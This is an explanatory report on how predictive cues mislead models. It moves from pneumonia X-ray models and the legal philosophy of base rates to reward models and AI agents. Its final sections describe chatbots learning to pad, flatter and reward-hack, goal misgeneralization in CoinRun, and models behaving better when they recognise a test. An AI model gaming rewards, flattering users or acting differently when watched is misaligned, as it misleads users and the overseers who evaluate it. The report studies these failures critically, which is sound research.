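### When the model changes the meaning of the cue

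Once a hospital acts on a model's output, the model can alter its own cues. Suppose a patient walks to the fixed scanner and has the lung finding, so the model gives a probability of 30.8%. This is above the 20% cut-off, so staff keep the patient in bed. The next X-ray comes from the bedside scanner and shows the same finding. The model now gives 72.7%, only because staff acted on its first output.

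If this happened to all 130 patients with the finding on the fixed scanner, the bedside group would grow from 500 to 630, of whom 240 would have pneumonia. That rate, 38.1%, is so close to the original 40% that a hospital checking its base rates would probably see nothing wrong. But only 200 of the 350 bedside patients with the finding, or 57.1%, would now have pneumonia, while the model would still predict 72.7%. Everyone with the finding would be in the bedside group, so the type of scanner would no longer help distinguish which of them were ill. Prior correction can't fix this, because the finding's likelihood ratio among bedside patients would have fallen from 4 to about 2.2.

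Predictions can also change the outcome. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that supplies the blood with oxygen, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance for such patients falls to zero. The opposite can happen with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond by preventing it, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

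A good AUC after deployment does not rule out harm of this kind. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example, to which this report adds figures. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer. Half have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these patients survive six months. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% survive. A model that ranks patients by tumour growth has an AUC of 0.60. The hospital then uses the model to reserve radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and without it only 20% of those patients survive. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

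Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for deciding treatment. If each group's predicted risk matched its outcomes at both times, the outcomes were the same at both times, so using the model didn't change them. A hospital therefore can't judge such a model by its accuracy alone, and has to know what would have happened to the patients without it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it only changes how an outcome comes about. If a patient would have died with or without ECMO, withholding it doesn't change the outcome, but the hospital never finds out whether the prediction was right.

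### Reporting the evidence and the base rate separately

Software could make the double count less likely by showing the 40% base rate for bedside patients alongside the finding's fourfold effect on the odds and the final 72.7%. The doctor could then see that the 72.7% already accounts for the scanner.

She could also replace the base rate when she has information the model lacks. Suppose the patient had a bedside scan only because of a broken leg, and she puts the chance of pneumonia before the X-ray at 10%. The odds become 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 30.8%. She couldn't have worked this out from the 72.7% without knowing which base rate it contained. In a similar example from Badgeley and colleagues, a doctor can see how much a model adds to a woman's fracture risk for being past menopause, and adjusts that amount if the woman takes hormone replacement therapy.

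If the model has weighed the scanner correctly, the evidence figure can be calculated by dividing the model's odds by the base-rate odds for that scanner in training, here (8/3) ÷ (2/3) = 4. Displaying it would also show when a model has little direct evidence. Badgeley and colleagues' image model did no better than guessing on fully matched patients, so an accurate figure for the bone itself would have been close to 1 for almost everyone.

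Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose a related separation for cues that record a doctor's suspicion. One model would predict risk from what the doctor did after seeing a scan, and another would predict it from the scan itself. If the first gave a low risk and the second a high one, either the doctor had missed something or the second model had misread the scan. Somebody should take another look in either case, but a single combined score would hide the disagreement.

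The main objection is that the evidence and the base rate may interact. Suppose bedside images are blurrier, so the finding multiplies the odds by 2 on the bedside machine and by 8 on the fixed one. A single published figure of 4 would then give probabilities of 72.7% for the bedside machine and 30.8% for the fixed one, when the correct values are 57.1% and 47.1%. The software can avoid this error by quoting the figure for the machine that took the image. That becomes impractical when the effect of a shadow on the odds also depends on the patient's age, weight and other illnesses, because there would be too many combinations to measure. A doctor who substitutes her own base rate also has to assume that the finding changes the odds as much in her patient as in the others. A model trained on all this information together can learn exceptions that a separate base rate and multiplier can't express.

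It is unclear how much separation would reduce accuracy. The gaps of 0.02 and 0.01 in Badgeley and colleagues' simulation suggest that the reduction may be small, but they combine the effects of lost interactions and double counting. Lübberstedt and colleagues found that hiding both glucose and age from their model reduced its AUC for diabetes by 0.017 more than the sum of the losses from hiding each alone. They interpret such results as a sign of interactions, but the same pattern would appear if the two inputs overlapped, because the model could partly make up for the loss of one by using the other.

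Software could still calculate the joint probability and display it as the main result, with the base rate and the strength of the image evidence beneath it. When interactions are strong, the parts won't multiply exactly to the total, and the display would need to warn the doctor.

### A study with real doctors

Whether this display would help depends on how doctors use a model's output. Badgeley and colleagues cite OsteoDetect, a fracture detector that raised its users' AUC from 0.84 to 0.89, according to an FDA letter. Such software can therefore help doctors, but comparing their performance with and without it doesn't show whether they counted any evidence twice.

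A study designed to find out would give doctors X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and randomly vary what the software displayed:

- the blind model's probability
- the probability from the model that uses the scanner
- the same probability with a note that it includes the scanner
- the same probability with the base rate and the image evidence shown separately

The doctors would state their own probability before and after seeing the display, and then decide whether to treat. The most useful cases would be those in which the scanner is evidence for disease and the lungs are evidence against it, or the reverse. For a patient on the fixed scanner with the finding, a doctor who accepts the scanner model's output should answer about 31%, and one who counts the scanner twice about 13%. The participants would need to know the patient's circumstances and how the hospital chooses its scanners, because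 volunteers reading anonymous images would have no context to count twice. For cues that record suspicion, the study could compare the doctor who ordered a test with a colleague who had not seen the patient. If the model's output mostly repeats the first doctor's judgement, it should improve the colleague's predictions more than the first doctor's.

Such a study could show which display leads to better judgements, but not whether patients do better once the software influences their care. To find that out, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use a model or not. They warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients and treatments may have changed.

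## Can a true base rate be the wrong ground for judging one person?

Some philosophers and lawyers think a base rate may be an improper reason for a conclusion about a particular person, even if it is accurate, holds at the hospital that uses it, and is counted only once. Most of their examples come from the law, where courts are reluctant to find against someone on statistics alone, even when the statistics are as reliable as a witness.

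### Gatecrashers, cabs and pellets

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses, and the organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. A civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%. Even so, it seems unjust for him to lose.

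Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, replies that the example misdescribes what courts do. A court tries a particular act, and the chance that this spectator made any particular one of the 501 fraudulent entries is only one in a thousand. But he accepts that the puzzle remains when everyone knows what the act was but not who did it.

Thomson (1986) gives two such cases in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*. In one, Mrs. Smith swerves at night to avoid a weaving taxi and crashes into a parked car. She can't see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operates six of every ten cabs in town, so there is a 60% chance that the taxi was theirs. In the other, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at the same man, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. One pellet kills him, and there is a 95% chance that it was Tice's. Thomson expects readers to be uncomfortable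 about holding Red Cab liable or convicting Tice of murder on these figures.

Her explanation is that the evidence lacks the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness thought the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why. Red Cab's share of the traffic doesn't explain anything about the accident, and isn't explained by it. A jury that relies on the share alone may reach the right verdict, but only by luck.

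*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a test called sensitivity to explain the discomfort with judging one person by a base rate. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose only ten of the thousand people at a stadium bought tickets, and a court convicts John, who was in the crowd, because 99% of the crowd were gatecrashers. Had John been one of the ten, the figure would have been the same and the court would still have convicted him. A video that appears to show John climbing the fence would support a sensitive belief, because it would probably not exist if he had bought a ticket.

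### Would a healthy patient have had the same result?

The bedside scanner's marks seem to fail this test. If staff used the scanner because a patient was generally frail, the marks would be on the film whether or not she had pneumonia. The lung finding passes, since four out of five healthy patients don't have it. But the final decision is what matters to a patient, and whether it passes depends on the cut-off as well as the cue. The table shows which patients in the imaginary hospital are flagged by the model that uses the scanner.

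| Cut-off | Bedside scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Patients with the finding | Nobody |
| 20% | Patients with the finding | Patients with the finding |
| 10% | Everybody | Patients with the finding |

At a cut-off of 10%, flagging a bedside patient is like convicting John, because the model would have flagged her whatever her lungs looked like. At 50%, the same problem arises for patients on the fixed scanner, because the model would clear them even if they were ill. At 20%, every decision depends on the patient's own lungs, although the scanner still changes the probabilities. The sensitivity objection therefore applies only to decisions in which the base rate determines the outcome regardless of the direct evidence.

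The result also depends on why the patient was too ill to walk. If pneumonia was the cause, then without it she would have gone to the fixed scanner, so the marks are sensitive evidence. Thomson uses a broader test, counting evidence as individualized if it shares a cause with the disputed fact. For example, if a red cab crashes four blocks further on and its driver is visibly drunk, that is evidence against Red Cab, because drunkenness would explain both accidents. Frailty can similarly explain both the bedside scan and the pneumonia. A metal token that shows only which hospital took the film is more like Red Cab's share of the traffic, unless patients went to that hospital because they were ill.

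### Whether accuracy should give way

Excluding good statistics means accepting more mistakes, and Enoch and colleagues doubt that sensitivity justifies them. They ask whether you would choose for your own children a criminal court that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, or one that ignores this requirement but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* disputes the assumption behind the choice, arguing that a concern for accuracy can itself justify treating statistical evidence differently from other evidence, even when both make guilt equally probable.

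Enoch and colleagues distrust statistical evidence in court for a practical reason. If 98% of a crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, each person there will be punished whether or not they buy a ticket, so the law gives them no reason to buy one. This argument hardly applies to diagnosis, because how a hospital reads X-rays doesn't affect whether people try to avoid pneumonia.

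Amit Pundik, a legal scholar, points out that people readily accept statistical evidence in medical diagnosis. Enoch and colleagues reply that people can be willing to act on a statistic without thinking it gives the doctor knowledge. That seems right, but it leaves a patient with little to complain about, since someone who needs antibiotics is not obviously worse off if her doctor relied on a high probability rather than knowledge.

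### An accurate rate applied too widely

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, finds a different flaw, which can affect a belief about a group before anyone applies it to an individual. A person who accepts a statistic also assumes, often without saying so, that it would hold in certain circumstances. Munton calls the statistic *projectable* to the unobserved cases it can legitimately be extended to. Someone can know the correct figure but be wrong about which cases it extends to, and will then make mistakes when reasoning from it.

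Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* describes a person who accepts an accurate figure for crime among Black Americans but takes it to show something about their nature, when it actually reflects poverty and oppression. He would then expect the figure to hold in circumstances where it would not. People can make the same mistake about morally neutral subjects, such as the heights of trees. Knowing why a statistic is true is one protection against this mistake.

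The 40% pneumonia rate among bedside patients could mislead a hospital in this way. Suppose 100 of the 500 are in bed for an unrelated reason, such as a broken leg, and only ten of them have pneumonia. The other 400 include 190 cases, so the overall rate is still 40%.

| Bedside patients | Pneumonia rate | Probability given the lung finding |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 40% | 72.7% |
| The 100 with an unrelated injury | 10% | 30.8% |
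| The other 400 | 47.5% | 78.4% |

The model's 72.7% is right for the whole group but far too high for someone with a broken leg, even when the hospital and its policies stay the same. The 40% is an average over patients who were too ill to move and patients who were in bed for another reason, and the model applies it to both. A patient who objects to being judged as one of a group may therefore have an ordinary factual complaint that she was put in the wrong group. Recording why each patient had a bedside scan would fix this.

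Dividing groups more finely does not answer every worry about base rates. Munton's later paper, *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023), argues that matching beliefs to the evidence can help us learn how things are while making it harder to learn how they could be. It can therefore be rational to neglect some demographic base rates. For example, a hospital that chose treatments by the past survival rates of a poor district might never discover how well people from that district would do with better care.

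### When the stakes raise the standard

*Moral encroachment* is the view that moral considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs. It extends the more familiar idea that practical stakes can do so. Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* describes a waiter who is "pretty sure" that no dish contains nuts. That is good enough for a diner who dislikes nuts but not for one with a deadly allergy, although both have the same evidence.

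Basu's main example is a social club with about 500 guests, five of them Black, and 50 staff, all Black. A member sees a well-dressed Black man and concludes that he works there. Given these numbers, she has a 91% chance of being right. Many people would accept a 90% forecast as grounds for believing that it will rain, but Basu thinks the member's belief is unjustified because a person, unlike rain, can be wronged by what someone believes about them. Renée Bolinger, as Gardiner describes her view, emphasises the harm that builds up when many people make the same mistake about members of the same group. Bolinger would allow an inference from a uniform but not from race.

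Moral stakes can also count in favour of a belief. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* starts from the fact that Black Americans are more likely to have their pain ignored and undertreated. It argues that a doctor should need less evidence than usual to believe a Black patient who reports pain, because disbelieving a patient in pain does serious harm.

A hospital could reach much the same decisions without changing its standards for belief. If wrongly dismissing someone's pain is very harmful, the cut-off for treating it should be low, but the estimated probability should still depend only on the evidence. This works when the harm comes from being mistaken. Basu's claim is stronger. She thinks a belief can wrong someone even if it is true, so better predictions would not remove that kind of wrong.

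Gardiner replies that these cases usually involve an ordinary failure to follow the evidence. The club example comes from an experience of the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a party at his club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check. She overlooked good evidence that he was not an attendant, since he was about eighty and every attendant was in uniform. People also tend to move from "probably" to a flat conclusion. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we are entitled to believe only that it was probably yellow. Ganya (2024), in *The credence of statistical generalisations should not categorically license outright rational belief*, reaches a similar conclusion about evidence-based medicine on moral grounds.

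Gardiner also argues that moral encroachment has odd consequences. A teacher who believed that half his class would do better than average, but out of kindness formed no view about the rest, would not be reasoning well. Some base rates about individuals also matter for justice. To see what is wrong with unequal imprisonment, one has to accept that being Black makes a particular American more likely to go to prison.

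Gardiner's reply applies well to a model that flags patients by scanner and ignores their lungs, because that model ignores evidence just as the woman at the club did. It applies less well to a calibrated model that uses everything in the image. Gardiner relies on the fact that people reason badly about groups, and such a model might not make their mistakes. The model would be closer to the faultless reasoner that defenders of moral encroachment have in mind, and we would then have to decide whether its conclusions could wrong anybody.

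### Scanners that carry income or race

A model that judges patients by which scanner was used can treat groups differently even if it never receives a patient's income or race. Income and insurance affect which hospital a person goes to and whether it admits her, and hospitals have different scanners.

Suppose that half of the imaginary hospital's patients come from a poor district. The hospital admits these patients less often, so they make up 30% of the patients scanned at the bedside and 70% of those scanned on the fixed scanner. Among patients on the same scanner, pneumonia is equally common in both districts. The table shows the share of ill patients that each model finds.

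| Model and cut-off | Poor district | Richer district |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner ignored, any of the three cut-offs | 80% | 80% |
| Scanner used, 50% | 51% | 72% |
| Scanner used, 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Scanner used, 10% | 93% | 98% |

The model's probabilities are correct for both districts, but at a 50% cut-off it misses about half of the ill patients from the poor district, because most of the people it never flags live there.

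Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that part of the signal in chest X-rays came from how staff had taken and processed the images. Adjusting for those technical differences, without using any demographic information, reduced a known tendency to underdiagnose some groups.

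Finding that a model encodes a trait doesn't prove that the model misuses it. Age, for instance, is visible in an X-ray and is also a risk factor for many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Alexander Brown and colleagues trained networks to predict both a disease and the patient's age, and varied how strongly training pushed the shared layers to keep or discard information about age. They then checked whether the performance gap between age groups changed with the amount of age information, and took such a change as evidence of a shortcut. In some cases the gap didn't change, so the unfairness must have had another source.

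The test measures whether a cue contributes to unequal performance, which is not quite the same as whether the cue is a bad reason. For the scanner in the imaginary hospital, the gap between districts would grow from zero to 22 percentage points at a 50% cut-off as the model learned to use the cue. At a 20% cut-off, there would be no gap. The cue and the probabilities are the same in both cases, so before running the test, a developer has to decide how the hospital will use the scores.

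In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested whether corrections for such gaps still work at another hospital. They used six collections of chest X-rays, as well as images of skin and eyes. Correcting for demographic shortcuts made models fairer on data like their training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new settings. The models that were fairest in new settings tended to be those that encoded less demographic information to begin with.

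The imaginary hospital shows one way this can happen. To help the poor district, the hospital lowers its cut-off to 20% for patients who live there and keeps it at 50% for those from the richer district. It then finds 80% of the ill in the poor district and 72% in the richer one, which narrows the gap from 22 points to eight. A second hospital adopts the same rule, but 70% of its *bedside* patients come from the poor district. There, the rule raises the share of the ill found in the poor district from 72% to 80% but leaves the share in the richer one at 51%, so the gap widens to 29 points. A model that ignores the scanner has no gap at either hospital.

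This supports removing the cue when nobody can check for such gaps locally, though patients care about more than fairness in this sense. A model can also close a gap without helping anyone, by doing worse for the group it used to serve better.

### Diagnosis, rationing and blame

We can compare different uses of the same probability with Thomson's distinction between the loss from acting on a false claim and the loss from failing to act on a true one. The more the first loss exceeds the second, the more assurance one needs before acting. With antibiotics, failing to treat pneumonia is usually the greater loss, and both losses fall on the patient. The patient therefore has good reason to want the most accurate estimate available, including whatever the scanner adds, provided the cut-off reflects her interests.

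When places are rationed, one patient's interest differs from everybody else's. Suppose the hospital has 100 places on a pneumonia ward for the 350 patients with the lung finding. If it gives them all to bedside patients, about 73 will go to people who have the disease, compared with about 57 in a lottery among all 350. But the 40 ill patients on the fixed scanner, whose lungs show the same finding, would each have had a 29% chance in the lottery and have none under this rule. Helping about 16 more ill people is a strong reason to use the scanner as a cue. Still, greater accuracy for the group doesn't resolve the complaint of a person who loses her place this way. If there is time, a further test for all 350 would serve her better than either rule.

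The objection to base rates is strongest when the conclusion is an accusation. Suppose software warns doctors that a patient may be misusing painkillers, based on a mark showing which clinic took her scan. Misuse might really be more common at that clinic. But a patient there who takes her tablets exactly as prescribed would still get the warning, so her own conduct would make no difference and, as in John's case, the warning would give her no reason to be careful. If the clinic serves mostly Black patients, the warning would also make doctors less likely to believe people whose pain they already undertreat. A doctor can respond to a high pneumonia score by treating the patient, but the usual response to this warning is to withhold treatment, and a wrongly suspected patient bears all the harm of the mistake.

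## Predictive cues in reward models and AI agents

A chatbot writes the text that people or other models judge, so it can produce a cue as well as respond to one, whereas an X-ray model can't change which scanner took the image.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same question. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. In the usual design, the difference between two answers' scores gives the logarithm of the odds that people would choose the first.

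Length, layout and agreement with the user help predict these choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that uses this cue predicts human choices better, so on the first view it should use it.

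### When every answer becomes long

Suppose that a chatbot gives short and long answers about equally often, and that 35% of the short answers and 65% of the long ones are good. People who compare a long answer with a short one choose the better one, or pick at random if they are equally good. In 42.25% of pairs, only the long answer is good, and in 45.5% the two are equally good, so the long answer wins 42.25% + 22.75% = 65% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons with length as its only input would score a long answer higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62.

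So far the cue is useful. Someone who always picked the longer of two answers would get a good one 65% of the time instead of 50%. But suppose one answer in a hundred is padded to twice the length of an ordinary long one. Padding doesn't change quality, and half of these answers are good. They are too rare to affect what the reward model learns, so it extends the pattern and gives them twice the bonus of an ordinary long answer, 1.24.

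Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training on such a score does. The standard objective favours high scores but penalises departures from the original chatbot. Its ideal solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × *e*^(β × score)

where β measures how strongly training pushes for a high score. Applied to the example, this gives:

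| β | Short | Ordinary long | Padded | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 63% | 2% | 54% |
| 3 | 12% | 78% | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 51% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Mild training improves the answers because it mostly replaces short answers with ordinary long ones. Strong training replaces both with padded ones. At β = 10, the longer of two answers is now less likely to be good. At β = 20, the average score is at its highest, but practically every answer has the same length, so length can't be used to tell good answers from bad ones.

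Training caused this population shift by changing the answers, while the users and their questions stayed the same. Measuring the new base rate and correcting the score would help only until the developers trained on the corrected score, because that training would change the answers again.

Good's theorem is no defence here because it concerns someone who observes evidence and then acts, whereas the chatbot creates the evidence itself. A barometer helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella, but pushing its needle towards "dry" doesn't stop the rain.

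Shapira and colleagues also prove a general result. If *g* measures some behaviour and *r* is the score, training changes the average of *g* by

Cov(*g*, *e*^(β*r*)) / E[*e*^(β*r*)]

with both quantities calculated for the original chatbot. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it is concentrated among answers with a high exponential weight. Under strong training, a few answers with extreme scores can dominate that weight. A behaviour can then spread even if it lowers the score on average, so a check of average scores might miss it.

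*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking for scores like this one, which correlate with quality in the original system. The system is reward hacking if optimising the score leaves true quality lower than it was at the start. The example does not quite meet this definition, but it would if padding made answers worse, for instance by burying the main point. In experiments with simulated tasks, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking even where the score and the true goal were clearly correlated. The correlation was weaker for the trained systems than for early versions of them, but still high.

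### Biases in current reward models

To measure how much reward models rely on a cue, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared four reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time, and they differed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

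Those figures don't show that the reward models overused every cue. People liked the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, and disagreement was only 12.6%. Jargon is a better example of a fault. It was a weak cue in the training data, where people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models gave it far more weight than people did when little else differed.

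To correct the reward models, the team took pairs of answers in which neither had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to score that answer lower. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so the training overcorrected. This supports the first view's warning against discarding a cue just because it is a surface feature.

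Overcorrection also appears in reward models whose developers tried to remove a preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with correct answers written in a concise version (about 171 words) and a padded one (about 477 words). An older model was more likely to score a correct answer above an incorrect one when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and were more likely to score the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was padded.

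Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They averaged a model's internal representations of padded answers and of concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that encodes length. They then removed the component along that direction from each answer's representation before the model computed its score. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

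The same approach did not work for agreement with the user. When a reward model ranked the right answer first without a suggestion, adding a wrong suggestion from the user made it favour the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, and the models apparently encode the useful and harmful kinds of agreement together. The test is also a little stricter than Bayes' rule, which allows a suggestion to change an answer that was only narrowly ahead.

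Whether favouring agreement is an error depends on what the score is for. Shapira and colleagues note that if a score comes from a direct check of correctness, such as a program's tests, a bias towards agreement is a specification failure. A score learned from human choices reflects what the raters liked. If they liked agreement, the reward model has predicted their choices correctly, and the mistake is using that prediction to measure how good an answer is.

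### When one cue replaces another

Correcting one bias in a reward model can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a reward model's score, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170. It also raised the model's expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same.

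Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty was responsible for the changes. Lamparth and colleagues attribute them to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models' tendency to score confident answers highly. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models picked the correct answer 22.6% less often, on average, when it began with an expression of uncertainty. Some accuracy may also have been lost simply because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning.

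Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers can't reveal such a substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting chatbots for which the reward model, the correction and every result on the fixed collection are identical. Training improves the first chatbot without side effects, improves the second but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another in the third, and makes the fourth worse by overcorrecting. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the collection would not help to tell the four apart.

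The remedy is to examine the chatbot's answers *after* training and to measure other cues as well as the corrected one. None of the 30 published corrections the team surveyed came with enough such evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. Even a thorough test would cover only the cues that researchers chose to measure.

### Training on ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding *ties* to the training data, which are pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in a cue such as length. The developers pick the "winner" of each pair at random, then train on it as usual. The equivalent for X-rays would be two images of the same patient, one from each scanner, which should get the same reading.

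Random labels work because of how training penalises mistakes. If a model gives the longer answer a 65% chance of winning, its loss is −ln 0.65 = 0.43 when that answer wins and −ln 0.35 = 1.05 when it loses. On ties, each happens half the time, so the average loss is 0.74. A model that ignored length and always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Training therefore reduces the bonus for length but not the one for quality, because the two answers in a tie don't differ in quality.

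If ties made up half the comparisons in the example, the longer answer would win 57.5% of all comparisons instead of 65%, and its bonus would fall from 0.62 to 0.30. Moya and colleagues prove a more general bound for a simplified model with small score differences. The share of the original reliance that remains is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

where α is the proportion of ordinary comparisons, and λ and σ² measure how much the cue differs within ordinary pairs and within ties. With α = 1/2 and λ = σ², this is one half, in line with the example. If σ² is five times λ, making a quarter of the data ties is enough to reduce the share to 37.5%. Ties with a large contrast in the cue are therefore more effective.

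The team tested the method on a small language model that recommended one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating affected which hotel was better. Details such as lobby size did not, but they predicted the better choice in training.

| Relation between irrelevant details and the better hotel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ties added |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 92% |
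| Removed | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

Developers may not need many ties if they choose them well. A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both answers equally, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, picked the ties with the largest score differences. In a similar hotel task with the relation reversed, 500 of these ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

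These are controlled tasks in which the researchers knew what made a hotel better. With real answers, somebody has to judge that two are equally good, and that judgement may be biased. For example, if people really find a list easier to use than a paragraph, labelling the two a tie would teach the model something false. A reader raised the objection about bias in a discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The person who replied conceded that the method can't improve on the best available judgement of ties, but argued that it can still remove cues that fool only a hastier judge.

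### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn to pursue a cue when it is scored on exactly the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so that end was a perfect cue for the coin's location. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

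An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the small difference may arise because the standard agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over only the last fifth of each level. But small changes don't always work. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

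In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered, so calling this a mistake requires knowing what the designers wanted.

### Whether more data would help

The 2% of levels helped because the coin was not always at the end in them. A million more levels with the coin at the end would have given the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand wall. Moya and colleagues prove a similar result for human preferences. In their simplified model, reliance on a misleading cue remains even with unlimited data from the same source. They add that this reliance does no harm as long as the cue's relation to quality stays the same.

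Some alignment researchers extend this argument to large models that learn by predicting a huge, fixed dataset. Varied data may not be enough, because the relation between a cue and the answer can depend on something nobody recorded. A model trained on pooled X-rays from a hundred hospitals with different scanner policies would learn the average pneumonia rate for bedside scans, which might be wrong at every hospital. The problem gets worse if the model chooses actions, because a model that treated the scanner as a cause of pneumonia might recommend moving every patient to the fixed machine to prevent it.

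The best reply is that large models also learn from textbooks, scientific papers and everyday explanations of cause and effect. People learn most of what they know about cause and effect this way, without running experiments. A capable model could work out that moving a patient to another scanner does not change whether the patient is ill, and it might recognise the hospital from other details and use the right disease rate. Further training on the results of its own actions could correct remaining mistakes.

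This is a strong reply to the claim that prediction alone must leave a model confused about causes, but it is less reassuring about behaviour. A chatbot could correctly explain that padding doesn't improve an answer and still pad its own answers if training rewarded padding.

### Believing and behaving

The three views so far mostly concern what a model should conclude from a cue, not how it should act on that conclusion. A chatbot may correctly infer from a question's wording that the user is a child, and give a simpler explanation. It may also infer that the user would enjoy hearing that a false claim is true. Both inferences can be sound, but the designers would want the chatbot to simplify its explanation and not to affirm the false claim.

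The difference matters most when the cue indicates that somebody is testing the model. Some recent models show signs of knowing when they are under evaluation. That knowledge is not itself a fault. But a model that behaves better *because* it recognises a test is misaligned on all three views, even if its inference is correct:

- The principle of total evidence supports the belief that a test is under way, but it doesn't supply a reason to behave worse at other times.
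- The good behaviour depends on a cue that is present in testing and absent in ordinary use, so it is unstable.
- The task is to serve users well, and whether anyone is checking has no bearing on that.
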